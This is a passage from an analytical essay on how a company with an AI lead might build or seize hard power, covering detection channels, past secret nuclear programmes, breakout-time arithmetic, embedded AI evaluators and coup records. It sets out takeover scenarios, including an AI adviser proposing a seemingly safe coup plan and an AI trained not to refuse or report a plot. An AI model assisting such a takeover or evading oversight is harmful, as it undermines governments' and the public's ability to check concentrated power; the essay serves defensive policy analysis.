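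Permits reveal less where the rules are lax or companies ignore them. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners* found that some data centres in Texas had built very large power sources under minor permits, with little or no public notice. *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* describes how the same news organisation used a drone with a thermal camera to film dozens of unpermitted gas generators running at a partly finished site in New Jersey. The footage provided evidence that the permit files could not, but only after the generators were in use. An assembly plant that runs on grid power and pollutes little might need only routine permits, which would reveal little about its products.

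**Company registers** can help show who controls a company. Business Insider had to match the names on its permits to parent companies, because developers often apply under another name. Meta, for instance, has used a company called Wildcat LLC. Developers usually do this to protect a land deal or a commercial plan, so it is weak evidence of bad intentions. Registers may also fail to reveal the owner. C4ADS studied Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and could conclude only that its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

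Knowing who owns a site doesn't always reveal who is using it, because AI companies rent much of their computing power and Epoch AI says the terms for any particular data centre are often secret. Chips are somewhat easier to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could match 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. They think the rest probably include about a million that nobody could trace, which would limit a hidden cluster to roughly that many chips.

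### People

**Job advertisements** can appear months before production starts, because a factory must train staff during construction. They often reveal skills and products that a building permit leaves out. At Yelabuga, recruitment helped analysts identify Albatross. Advertisements can also mislead. NV's *Russia expanding drone plant in Alabuga, satellite images show* reports that a programme there offered young foreign women an education and then used them as cheap labour. A group that needed few workers would post few advertisements, so this evidence will weaken as factories automate.

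**Suppliers** know about orders before anything reaches the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' public statements and private documents to find hidden data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips. For robots, the order books of reducer makers could reveal the size of a fleet months before it was ready, but not its purpose.

**Whistleblowers** are the most likely to know the factory's purpose. An engineer who has seen the robots' software, or heard the executives discuss it, can report what no image or permit contains. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also counts spies, accidental leaks and official interviews as human sources, and rates their use as highly feasible within a year. Nobody can predict when a whistleblower will come forward, and it may be after the factory opens.

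A project is also more likely to be reported when more people know about it. Suppose each worker independently has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 1,000 workers, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%. With 50 workers, it is only 5%. Legal protection and a safe way to report could help make up for the smaller number. If they raised each of the 50 workers' chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report would be about 64%.

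Tips from outsiders can also help, even when their suspicions are mistaken. OPB's *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (2026) describes an investigation that began when somebody called a reporter about the steam from data centres' cooling towers. The reporter found nothing unusual about the towers in public records, but noticed large stores of diesel fuel, which led to the story about generators.

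### Combining five weak channels

None of these channels has to be reliable on its own. Suppose five of them each have a 30% chance of exposing a project in a given year. Each then has a 70% chance of missing it. If they are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is

1 − 0.7^5 = 83%.

In practice, channels can fail together. If regulators exempt a site's generators from permits, as Mississippi did for xAI's turbines, reporters, databases and analysts that rely on permits may all miss the site. In every row of the next table, each channel still has a 30% chance, on average, of detecting the site.

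| How the channels are related | Chance that at least one exposes the project |
|---|---|
| Independent | 83% |
| Half of projects are hard to spot (10% per channel) and half are easier (50%) | 69% |
| Half of projects escape every channel, and the rest face 60% per channel | 49% |
| All five succeed or fail together | 30% |

A sixth channel that relies on the same permits would therefore add little. A whistleblower programme would add more, because an employee can report a site that appears in no public record.

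When AI shortens construction, it also shortens the time in which anyone can notice the project. If the independent channels work at a steady rate, they have a 97% chance of exposing a project that takes two years, 83% for one year, and 59% for six months. The 30% figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured the rate for a project of this kind.

### Why most alarms would be false

Exposure is useful only if somebody can tell the dangerous site from the harmless ones. Imagine a test that flags 80% of hostile factories and only 1% of innocent ones. A country has 5,000 innocent factories and one hostile one. On average, the test flags 50 innocent factories and 0.8 hostile ones, so the chance that any single alarm is right is

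0.8 / (0.8 + 50) = 1.6%.

The test is accurate by most standards, but hostile factories are so rare that nearly all its alarms are false. If officials think there is only a 10% chance that a hostile factory exists, the probability that an alarm is correct falls to 0.16%.

The test would still be useful, since investigators could look at about 50 factories instead of 5,001. They could then apply a second test based on different evidence. The table assumes that each further test is as accurate as the first and independent of the others.

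| Tests that flag the site | Innocent sites flagged by all of them | Chance that they all flag the hostile site | Chance that a flagged site is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 80% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 64% | 56% |
| 3 | 0.005 | 51% | 99% |

Requiring more tests makes an alarm more trustworthy but misses more hostile sites. An observer who required three would miss the hostile factory about half the time. A sensible system would use a simple test to decide where to ask questions and require much stronger evidence before closing a factory. Real tests would also overlap, since a secretive but harmless robot company might set off several alarms at once by having an obscure owner, its own generators and unusually large orders for parts.

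### From evidence to action

Officials are easiest to persuade when the evidence shows a clear breach of a rule. After the flight over Colossus 1 showed 20 more turbines than xAI had applied for, public complaints led the company to start removing the extras, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By July 2025 xAI had permission for 15 turbines, and an image from October shows 12. Anyone with a recent image could compare the number of turbines on site with the number permitted.

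There is no such limit for robots, and no image can show that a company plans to use them against the government. Koopmanschap and Barten have in mind an international agreement that would define a violation, but they end their analysis at detection and leave open what should happen next. Without a comparable rule for factories, an observer could find a site and identify its products and owner but would have no violation to report.

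## Secret programmes of the past and how they were exposed

Governments and private groups have hidden large projects before, and a few cases are well documented: two Iranian uranium plants, a Syrian reactor, a nuclear smuggling network and a Japanese sect. They give a rough idea of how long secrecy lasts. The public often finds out late, because an intelligence service may know about a site for years before anyone else does.

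### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile announced that Iran was building a large nuclear site at Natanz. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether countries use nuclear material peacefully, asked Iran about it the next month. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), a visit planned for October did not take place until February 2003. By then, a pilot plant for enriching uranium was almost complete. Iran was building a much larger plant beside it for more than 50,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

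Construction at Natanz began in 2001, and the site stayed out of public view for little more than a year. The research behind it stayed secret far longer. Iran first told the IAEA that this work had begun about five years earlier, but later in 2003 it admitted that the work had started in 1985.

Iran probably did not breach its obligations by building the plants in secret. Until February 2003, it had to provide a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant. It also did not have to declare a Tehran workshop for making centrifuge parts, because the rules did not count such a workshop as a nuclear facility. Iran at first refused to let inspectors into the workshop, and later in 2003 it admitted that it had also tested centrifuges there with uranium, which it should have reported. Rules for robots could leave a similar gap if they covered finished robots but not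 the factories that make their parts.

Iran then agreed to report any new nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one. Its next secret plant, inside a mountain at Fordow near Qom, therefore broke a clear rule. Iran told the IAEA about Fordow on 21 September 2009, and the United States, Britain and France revealed it publicly four days later. Heinrich (2009), in *IAEA sees risk Iran hiding more nuclear activity*, reported that, according to Western diplomats, Iran disclosed the plant because it had learned that their spy services knew about it.

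Iran said it began building its enrichment site near Qom in the second half of 2007. The IAEA reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009) that satellite images show building work there from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. The earlier work was probably for something else. Brannan (2009), in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed*, concluded that the site began as one of many military tunnels and that Iran chose it for enrichment only after March 2005. Anyone who looked at images of the tunnels in 2005 would have had no reason to single them out. A group that refitted an old car plant would be similarly hard to spot, since an observer would see no cleared land or new roof.

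Inspectors reached Fordow within five weeks of Iran's letter and found room for about 3,000 centrifuges but none installed. The site was therefore exposed before it could enrich uranium, but exposure did not end Iran's programme. By November 2009 Natanz had about 3,900 centrifuges in operation and another 4,800 installed but not running. Nobody bombed either site until June 2025, nearly 23 years after the exile group's announcement.

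### Al Kibar

Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, in about 2001. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how American officials found it. By 2003 they thought that contacts between Syrian and North Korean officials were probably nuclear, but they did not know where any work was going on. In 2005 they learned which region it was in. They then searched satellite images and found a large building near the Euphrates. Its exterior was already complete, and it had no visible power supply or cooling system to suggest a reactor.

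The Americans settled the matter in spring 2007, when they obtained several dozen photographs taken with a handheld camera inside and outside the building. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to the satellite images. Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007, when the reactor was perhaps weeks from being able to start. If construction had gone a fifth faster, Syria would have finished before the photographs arrived.

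The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but even then only low confidence that it was for weapons, because they had found no other parts of a weapons programme. They believed it was for weapons mainly because they could think of no other use for it. Israel struck the building despite this uncertainty. The United States had considered diplomacy backed by a threat of force, and after the strike it kept its findings from the public for seven months to avoid a wider war.

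The rest of the programme took much longer to find. At the 2008 briefing, a reporter asked where Syria would have got the uranium fuel, and the officials had no answer they could share. In July 2026 Syria's new government told the IAEA about an undeclared site. Inspectors had to tear down walls there to reach about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, according to *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Israel had been watching what seems to be the same store for about two years, but officials in the new Syrian government said they had not known what was in it.

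The IAEA has confirmed that Syria was building a reactor and had made fuel for it. But its head, Rafael Grossi, still says that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*).

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's work on enriching uranium, also sold the technology abroad. In February 2004 he admitted on television that he had secretly supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea over two decades. His network bought many of its parts from ordinary engineering firms, which makes it the best precedent for a group that rents its manufacturing.

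One of these firms was Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a Malaysian company with about 30 permanent staff. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) reported that B.S.A. Tahir, a businessman in Dubai who worked with Khan, offered SCOPE an order in 2001 for what he described as oil and gas parts. SCOPE made 14 kinds of component and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the time. Tahir sent the firm a technical consultant, who took back the drawings after the firm finished each part. The consultant said this was to protect trade secrets, and the staff accepted the explanation.

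The police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know what the parts were for. The police had a reason to be lenient, because the prime minister's son was the biggest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company, according to AFP's *PM vows 'no favours' probe into son's alleged Libyan nuclear link* (2004). But their conclusion is believable, because Malaysia's nuclear regulator, after seeing photographs of the parts, said they could fit many industrial or household machines and that nobody could tell their use without seeing much more of the assembly.

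American and British intelligence exposed the scheme through its suppliers. In *Remarks at the National Defense University*, President Bush (2004) said that their officers had spent several years following the network's members, recording conversations and penetrating its operations. They tracked a shipment from Malaysia to Dubai and saw it loaded onto a German-owned ship, the BBC China. German and Italian authorities stopped the ship on its way to Libya in October 2003 and found centrifuge parts in containers listed as used machinery. Libya agreed to give up its programme that December.

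Tahir told the police that the seizure missed other equipment for Libya's programme on the same ship, and that a further consignment reached Libya afterwards. The New Republic's *Indefensible* complained that American intelligence had watched Khan for years without acting. Waiting probably helped the agencies identify more of the network, but it also gave Khan's customers more time to buy.

For rented manufacturing, the lesson is that suppliers can't report what they don't suspect. The earlier example gave a 79% chance of at least one report from 30 suppliers, each with a 5% chance of making one. If 25 of them have no suspicions at all, the chance falls to

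1 − 0.95^5 = 23%.

A requirement to name the final user might have helped here, because SCOPE's paperwork ended with a trading company in Dubai.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the closest precedent for a private group secretly arming itself in its own country. Shoko Asahara founded it in 1984 as a yoga school, and the Tokyo metropolitan government recognised it as a religious corporation in 1989. This status brought tax breaks and made officials reluctant to interfere. By 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia. Some estimates put its wealth as high as $1 billion, though liquidators later recovered far less. The money came from members' donations and businesses such as computer shops and restaurants. The sect owned land and plants at Kamikuishiki, a village near Mount Fuji, where members did much of the work.

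The sect's leaders began arming it in about 1990, after all 25 of its candidates lost in a parliamentary election. The police already had reason to look closely at the sect. In November 1989 a lawyer who represented members' families had vanished with his wife and baby son, and a relative found one of the sect's badges in their flat.

Neighbours in Kamikuishiki complained about the compound for years, and in July 1994 they reported foul fumes. That autumn, police tested the soil and found suspicious traces, and the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the results on 1 January 1995. The police did not raid the compound until 22 March, two days after the sect killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway.

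The police were slow partly because they feared accusations of religious persecution, and partly because separate prefectural forces each held some of the evidence. Police might also hesitate to investigate a company with powerful friends. The sect had heard that the police were planning a raid, which seems to have hastened the attack. This suggests that a government should not let a group learn of its suspicions long before it is ready to act.

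### How long the secrets lasted

The table counts the years from the start of secret work to public exposure. Several of the starting dates are approximate.

| Case | Work began | First known suspicion | Made public | Years hidden | What gave it away | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz site | 2001 | by August 2002 | August 2002 | 1 | An exile group | Inspection 6 months after exposure |
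| SCOPE's orders | 2001 | by October 2003 | February 2004 | 2 | Agents who followed the parts | Seizure before exposure |
| Fordow | 2006 | before September 2009 | September 2009 | 3 | Western intelligence | Inspection a month after exposure |
| Aum Shinrikyo | about 1990 | July 1994 | January 1995 | 5 | Neighbours and soil tests | Raid 8 months after the report of fumes |
| Al Kibar | 2001 | 2003 | September 2007 | 6 | Photographs from inside | Air strike months after the photographs |
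| Khan's exports | mid-1980s | by 2000 | early 2004 | almost 20 | Agents inside the network | Seizure about 3 years after suspicion |

Leaving out Khan's exports as a whole, which had no single site, the median is three years. If the chance of exposure were the same every year, a median of three years would imply an annual chance of

1 − 0.5^(1/3) = 21%.

This is far below the 83% in the earlier example of five independent channels. At 21% a year, the chance of exposure before the plant could make robots would be about 24% for the car plant conversion, which takes 14 months, and 49% for the new Western factory, which takes 35.

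Five cases are too few to support a precise figure, and counting only public exposure understates detection, because a government can act on what its spies know. Intelligence agencies knew about Fordow, Al Kibar and the Malaysian parts before the public did. A private group is also easier to investigate than a foreign state, since a company can't lawfully turn away police who have a warrant, while Iran could put off inspectors for months. Even so, these cases give little reason to expect that a project lasting about a year would be exposed before it was finished.

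### What the record leaves out

The table omits programmes that nobody has found. Suppose ten secret projects began in 2000, and outsiders exposed five of them after three years each. A list of known cases would give an average time to exposure of three years, even though the other five would still be secret today.

Some long-hidden projects become known only because a government chooses to reveal them. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs. Other countries had long suspected a weapons programme, but the public had no confirmation until South Africa's president announced in 1993 that the country had dismantled the bombs. The IAEA had no record of Syria's uranium store until a new government disclosed it almost 19 years after the air strike. Fordow also left the IAEA less confident that Iran had no other hidden plants.

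The record is also biased in the other direction, because a project may end before anyone writes about it if a supplier refuses a strange order or a local official blocks a site. Including these early failures would shorten the average. They probably matter less than the projects that were never found, but nobody can count either group.

The table's cases also predate cheap daily satellite images, which became available for most of the world's land in about 2017. These would probably have helped at Al Kibar, where the Americans' only good early pictures showed a finished exterior. Images from each week of construction could have shown parts of the reactor before the walls and roof covered them. Daily images would have helped much less at Fordow, where the tunnels were already visible and looked like many other tunnels.

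### A project with few workers

An AI-run project would have fewer people who could give it away. This matters most for evidence from inside, which proved decisive at Al Kibar and in the Khan case. Intelligence agents could still try to recruit members of the group, but they might have nobody else to approach.

The number of workers matters less than how many of them understand the project. SCOPE had about 30 staff, and apparently none of them knew enough to raise the alarm. Machines would remove the need to deceive workers, but Khan's associates deceived theirs without much trouble. Aum had thousands of members, and some left and spoke to outsiders, but this did not prevent its attack.

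A project without workers would still have all its plans, orders and instructions on computers. The American officials would not say how they got the photographs of Al Kibar, but later press reports said Israeli agents had copied them from a Syrian official's computer. An AI system that refused to help or reported the plan could take the place of a human informant, unless the group had trained it not to.

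A factory without workers would still have neighbours and need suppliers, land and energy. Aum's neighbours noticed the fumes without inside knowledge. A robot project would need reducers from the few companies that make them, and a large site would need a grid connection or its own generators. Investigators can trace these without an informant, as they traced the parts from Malaysia to the BBC China.

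It would be harder to establish the purpose of a robot factory than it was in any of the nuclear cases. Photographs from inside the factory would be weaker evidence of purpose than the photographs of the reactor at Al Kibar, because robots have many more uses than a reactor.

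## Industrial growth in the open and the time left to respond

A company that builds its factories openly has no secret site for investigators to find. In the version of self-built hard power that Davidson describes in his interview with 80,000 Hours, an AI company moves into materials, construction, manufacturing, energy, electronics and robotics, and gradually re-equips existing industry with its own technology. It makes no weapons at first, and people welcome the growth it brings. Davidson thinks that if the armed forces are slow to adopt new technology in the meantime, the company could eventually switch to military production and seize power within a few months.

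Growing openly takes longer than setting up a few secret drone factories, so the company has to keep its AI lead for longer. But it can borrow and hire like any other business, and it can use the money from sales to pay for the next factory.

In an illustrative scenario from Forethought, a company raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. It turns to arms only when the government tries to break it up as a monopoly. The chief executive then orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, uses them against key military and government officials, and takes over as head of state.

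The chief executive might not have planned this from the start. Davidson finds it more plausible that a powerful person keeps seeking influence and considers seizing power only late, perhaps when an AI adviser offers a plan that looks safe. In that case, a whistleblower would have no plot to report during the years of growth, and officials would have to judge the company by what it could do.

### Breakout time

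In nuclear policy, breakout time usually means how long a country would need, once it decided to, to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It doesn't include the time needed to build the bomb itself. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to lengthen breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, so that other governments would have time to respond.

For industry, *breakout time* is the time needed to turn a civilian industrial base into usable military force once the decision is made. American military planners studied a similar question during the Cold War, using Leontief's input-output tables to examine how fast industry could switch to making arms, as Binder notes in AI Frontiers.

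Part of the breakout time goes on preparation, such as changing the design, getting parts and testing. The rest goes on production. If preparation takes P months and the factory makes R drones a month, then N drones take

P + N/R months.

The next table uses Davidson's guess that 10,000 drones might be enough for a coup. The preparation times are assumptions.

| Drones the factory can make in a year | Months to make 10,000 | Breakout time with 5 months of preparation | Breakout time with 1 month of preparation |
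|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 | 17 | 13 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 5.1 | 1.1 |

The first tenfold increase in capacity cuts the breakout time by almost 11 months, and the second cuts it by only about one month. Once a company is large, preparation takes up nearly all of that time. Controls on weapons and their parts therefore matter more as the company grows.

A peacetime example gives some idea of how fast a factory can be converted. In March 2020, General Motors and the ventilator maker Ventec began preparing a car-parts plant in Kokomo, Indiana, to make ventilators. They delivered the first ones in April and finished a government order for 30,000 by about the start of September. But Ventec already had an approved design, and the government wanted the project to succeed. A company preparing a coup would not have such outside help, though better AI might make up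 for some of it.

General-purpose robots shorten the preparation because they can change jobs without new tooling. Some uses of force, such as holding a building, might need only new software. Existing defence contracts shorten it further, because a military supplier already has approved designs, licences, test sites and staff who expect to make weapons. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson, thinks that a company with an AI lead would probably be a military contractor and could keep the equipment instead of delivering it. However, the American government places its own inspectors at many large contractors' plants, so it might also notice the preparation sooner.

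Needing explosives lengthens the preparation. In the United States, anyone who makes or buys them needs a federal licence or permit, and inspectors can check how they are stored. Some military parts come from only a few licensed firms, which would want to know why a robot maker needed them. Testing also takes time, even if the group skips some of it.

Staff could refuse to take part. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a lawful contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company let the contract lapse. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote plainly illegal software to cheat emissions tests. Davidson cites that case as evidence that companies can get large teams to break the law, and Wiblin suspects it happened step by step. Refusal is also a weaker safeguard if robots do most of the work.

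### The response margin

The breakout time has to be compared with how long the government needs. The *response margin* is

breakout time − time to notice − time to decide and act.

The time to act runs until officials have actually stopped production, which may be well after they sign an order. Suppose that breakout takes 6 months, that officials notice after 2 and that they need another 5 to decide and act. The margin is

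6 − 2 − 5 = −1 month,

so the company is ready a month before the government can stop it. The table shows how the margin changes if inspectors visit every month and would recognise a switch to weapons, or if the government settles its legal powers and plans in advance. The times are again illustrative.

| Case | Breakout | Notice | Decide and act | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
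| Monthly inspections | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Powers and plans ready in advance | 6 | 2 | 2 | +2 |
| Both | 6 | 1 | 2 | +3 |
| Military supplier, no precautions | 3 | 2 | 5 | −4 |
| Military supplier, both precautions | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the starting case, even instant detection would leave a margin of only one month. Deciding faster helps more, because deciding takes most of the time.

Officials won't know the breakout time exactly. If they think 3, 6 and 9 months are equally likely, a government that needs 7 months in all to respond would be in time in one case out of three. If it needed 5 months, it would be in time in two. To be in time in all three, it would have to respond in less than 3 months.

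The margin can also disappear through ordinary growth. Suppose a company can make 10,000 drones a year and needs 5 months to prepare, while the government needs 7 months in all to respond. The government then has a margin of 10 months. If the company's capacity doubles every year, the margin falls to 4 months after one year, 1 month after two and minus half a month after three, although the company has done nothing military. An official who had correctly judged the company harmless would need to reassess it every year.

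In Forethought's scenario, the company starts switching to weapons production when it learns that the government means to break it up, so the legal process uses up time the government has to respond. Breaking up a company can take years. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025. The suit that broke up the telephone company AT&T began in 1974, and the break-up took effect in 1984. Such a lawsuit might be a good way to limit a company that can't arm itself, but if the company can, officials should probably secure anything that could be used for weapons before they sue.

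A company may only need to threaten to switch its factories to weapons. Davidson suggests that it might get its way without making a single weapon if everyone knows that it controls the industrial base and could seize power. But officials would learn of the danger from the threat itself, which reduces the time to notice to zero. A threat is therefore most dangerous when officials need longer to act than the company needs to arm itself. In the starting case, the government would have a month to spare and could defy the threat. The military supplier with a breakout time of 3 months could finish arming 2 months before the government acted, so its threat would be much more credible.

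### Does it help that everyone can see?

A government that can see the industrial growth has years to prepare. Officials can visit the factories, count the robots and pass laws while the company is still too weak to resist. They can also act fast when they already have the legal means. As AI Frontiers notes, the American government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. When Truman seized the steel mills, the government held them for about eight weeks before it lost in court. That might be long enough to remove weapons or crucial parts from a factory, even if the owners later got it back.

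Davidson's main reason for optimism is that power is still widely distributed, and nearly everybody who has some of it would lose from a takeover. That argument is stronger for an open build-up than for a secret one, because the people who would lose can watch it happen.

However, observers may not agree on what they are watching. The company can truthfully say that it makes general-purpose robots, and experts may disagree about how easily it could arm them. Every step towards dominance, such as buying a car plant or winning a defence contract, may be legal and useful. Iran shows how long an ambiguous threat can last. By 2024 American officials put its nuclear breakout time at a week or two, but Israel and the United States did not attack its nuclear sites until June 2025. Iran hadn't built a bomb by then, so being able to break out quickly doesn't mean that anyone is about to do so.

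Officials may also depend on the company, which by then might run power stations, supply the army and employ people in many electoral districts. Davidson points out that an AI company could combine personalised lobbying with new jobs in a legislator's home area. Members of Parliament who held shares in the East India Company protected it in a similar way. Some officials might share the company's aims. Davidson and Wiblin discuss a president who protects such a company by not enforcing the laws against private weapons, then uses its robots to stay in office.

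Competition between governments makes limits harder to impose. Binder argues that if one American state restricts the robots, the factories will move to a neighboring state, and that if the United States restricts them while China does not, China will end up with a far larger industrial base. This is a strong argument against banning robots but a weaker one against inspecting them, because an inspection costs a company much less than moving its factories would.

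The legal problem is the easiest of these to fix, since legislators can write rules before any company is large enough to block them. Dependence is harder to fix, and it increases as the company grows. Being able to see the growth is therefore most useful early, although that is when officials have the least reason to worry.

### Oversight of what factories could make

Forethought recommends that both the executive and the legislature supervise any private company's research into weapons that could enable a coup, so that a president in league with the company would not be its only overseer. This should lengthen the time a company needs to prepare, because it could not already have a tested design when it decided to break out. The American registration rules for arms makers don't provide this supervision, because they focus on manufacture and export and exempt some research.

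Forethought also wants AI companies to disclose what their systems can do, including those they use only internally, and who uses them, for what and with how much computing power. Where publication would be dangerous, it suggests telling a significant number of employees, officials, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies. These disclosures would help officials estimate breakout times, because a company whose AI can redesign a product in a day needs less preparation than one whose engineers take months. Officials would also need information about factories, parts and stocks.

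A third proposal is to buy military systems from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could enable a coup by subverting the systems it provides. Forethought adds that the suppliers should not all rely on the same company's AI. Having several suppliers would also make the army less dependent on each one, so it could keep operating if the government shut one down. An AI lead makes this proposal harder to carry out, because if one company's robots are far better than everyone else's, buying from its rivals means accepting worse equipment, which generals may not want to do.

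Forethought suggests giving autonomous weapons an off-switch that people can operate remotely and that works even if the AI does not behave as intended. It suggests similar safeguards for general-purpose robots that could quickly become a military force. A working switch could cut the time needed to act against a robot that has one from months to minutes, but it would not stop robots that the company had built without one. Whoever held the switch would also gain a good deal of power, so using it should probably require several people to agree.

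A natural addition is a duty to report large robot fleets. To be useful against a force of 10,000 drones, the threshold would have to be well below that number, perhaps 1,000 machines. Officials would also need to add up the fleets of all companies with the same ultimate owner, since Davidson warns that a network of subsidiaries could hide who is in control. Reports once a quarter would be too slow on their own. They could leave a switch unnoticed for three months, and the margin in the starting case would then be

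6 − 3 − 5 = −2 months.

A company about to seize power might well file a false report. But that would break a clear rule, so an inspector who counted more robots than the company had declared would have grounds to act immediately.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is a partial precedent for reporting physical capacity. It told companies to report their large computing clusters, including each cluster's location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

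Current law covers only parts of the problem. Owners in the United States must register most drones before flying them outdoors, but there seems to be no similar federal register for humanoids. Flying an armed drone without permission can bring a civil penalty of up to $25,000, which would do little to deter anyone planning a coup. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The European Union requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. None of these rules requires a company to tell officials how quickly its factories could switch to making weapons.

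### What embedded evaluators would see

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators can watch models in training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and talk to employees, but there are no standards yet for what they may see or how they should report it.

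Anthropic has given METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, the widest access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like". Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built.

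Plans to buy a robot maker don't obviously fall into those categories, so METR might be able to report them if it heard of them. But it might not hear of them, because its job is to assess the risks of models, and Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR's researchers like colleagues who work on alignment (making AI do what people intend). Those researchers might know nothing about a robotics subsidiary in another city.

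Readers may also learn much less than the evaluators do. Anthropic had broader rights over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could remove any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. A company could give a similar reason for keeping its factory plans private.

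OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. Neither assignment covers factories or hardware orders, and both are shorter than the six-month breakout time used above.

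NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of that promise, but welcomes it as a voluntary step with credible partners. He also thinks OpenAI may have met its weaker commitment, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

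The larger problem is that these evaluators, as in Apollo's study, look for AI that disobeys the people in charge. In Davidson's scenario the AI obeys them, so a company could pass such a test and still be dangerous.

Evaluators could be more useful if they studied what the company's AI was working on. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. If much of a company's AI work went into factory plans or weapons designs, someone with this information might notice before the company ordered any machines. Evaluators would need permission to ask about such work, investigate it at subsidiaries and tell officials what they found.

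Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners at large banks. Unlike METR, which can only publish its findings, those examiners work for regulators that can order a bank to change what it does.

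## Seizing power by commanding assets others own

The most serious objection to treating industry as a bottleneck is that a group with an AI lead might take over machines the state already owns. The leaders of a coup rarely own the army they use, and they do not have to build its barracks or make its rifles. If the group could take command of an army in the same way, the time it takes to build factories and robots would not hold it back. Factory inspections would not reveal such a plan.

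### The record of coups

Coups were common in the later twentieth century, and about half succeeded. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson puts the number at 400 attempts and more than 200 successes. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. They included any illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the chief executive, and defined success as holding power for at least seven days.

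| Region | Attempts, 1950–2010 | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 87 |
| Americas | 145 | 70 |
| Middle East | 72 | 33 |
| Asia | 59 | 33 |
| Europe | 12 | 4 |

A success rate of one half probably makes coups look easier than they are, because Powell and Thyne leave out plots that never became open attempts. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Plotters succeeded in 54% of the attempts, or 41% if conspiracies count as failures.

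These figures are also weak evidence of how a private group would fare. Powell and Thyne exclude attempts by mercenaries and foreign governments. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) covers 474 coups and finds that soldiers led most of them and civilians only a few.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson could not think of a coup by a weapons manufacturer. Such a company needs soldiers to use its weapons, and an army buys from several companies, which would all have to conspire. The nearest corporate precedent he offers is a coup that a company in the American fruit trade arranged in a much poorer country.

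Small groups of mercenaries have occasionally seized power. In 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard landed in the Comoros, a small island state in the Indian Ocean, with about 50 men and overthrew the president. This is weak evidence about large states, because the Comoros was so small that a few dozen men could overpower the guards.

### Why soldiers go along with a coup

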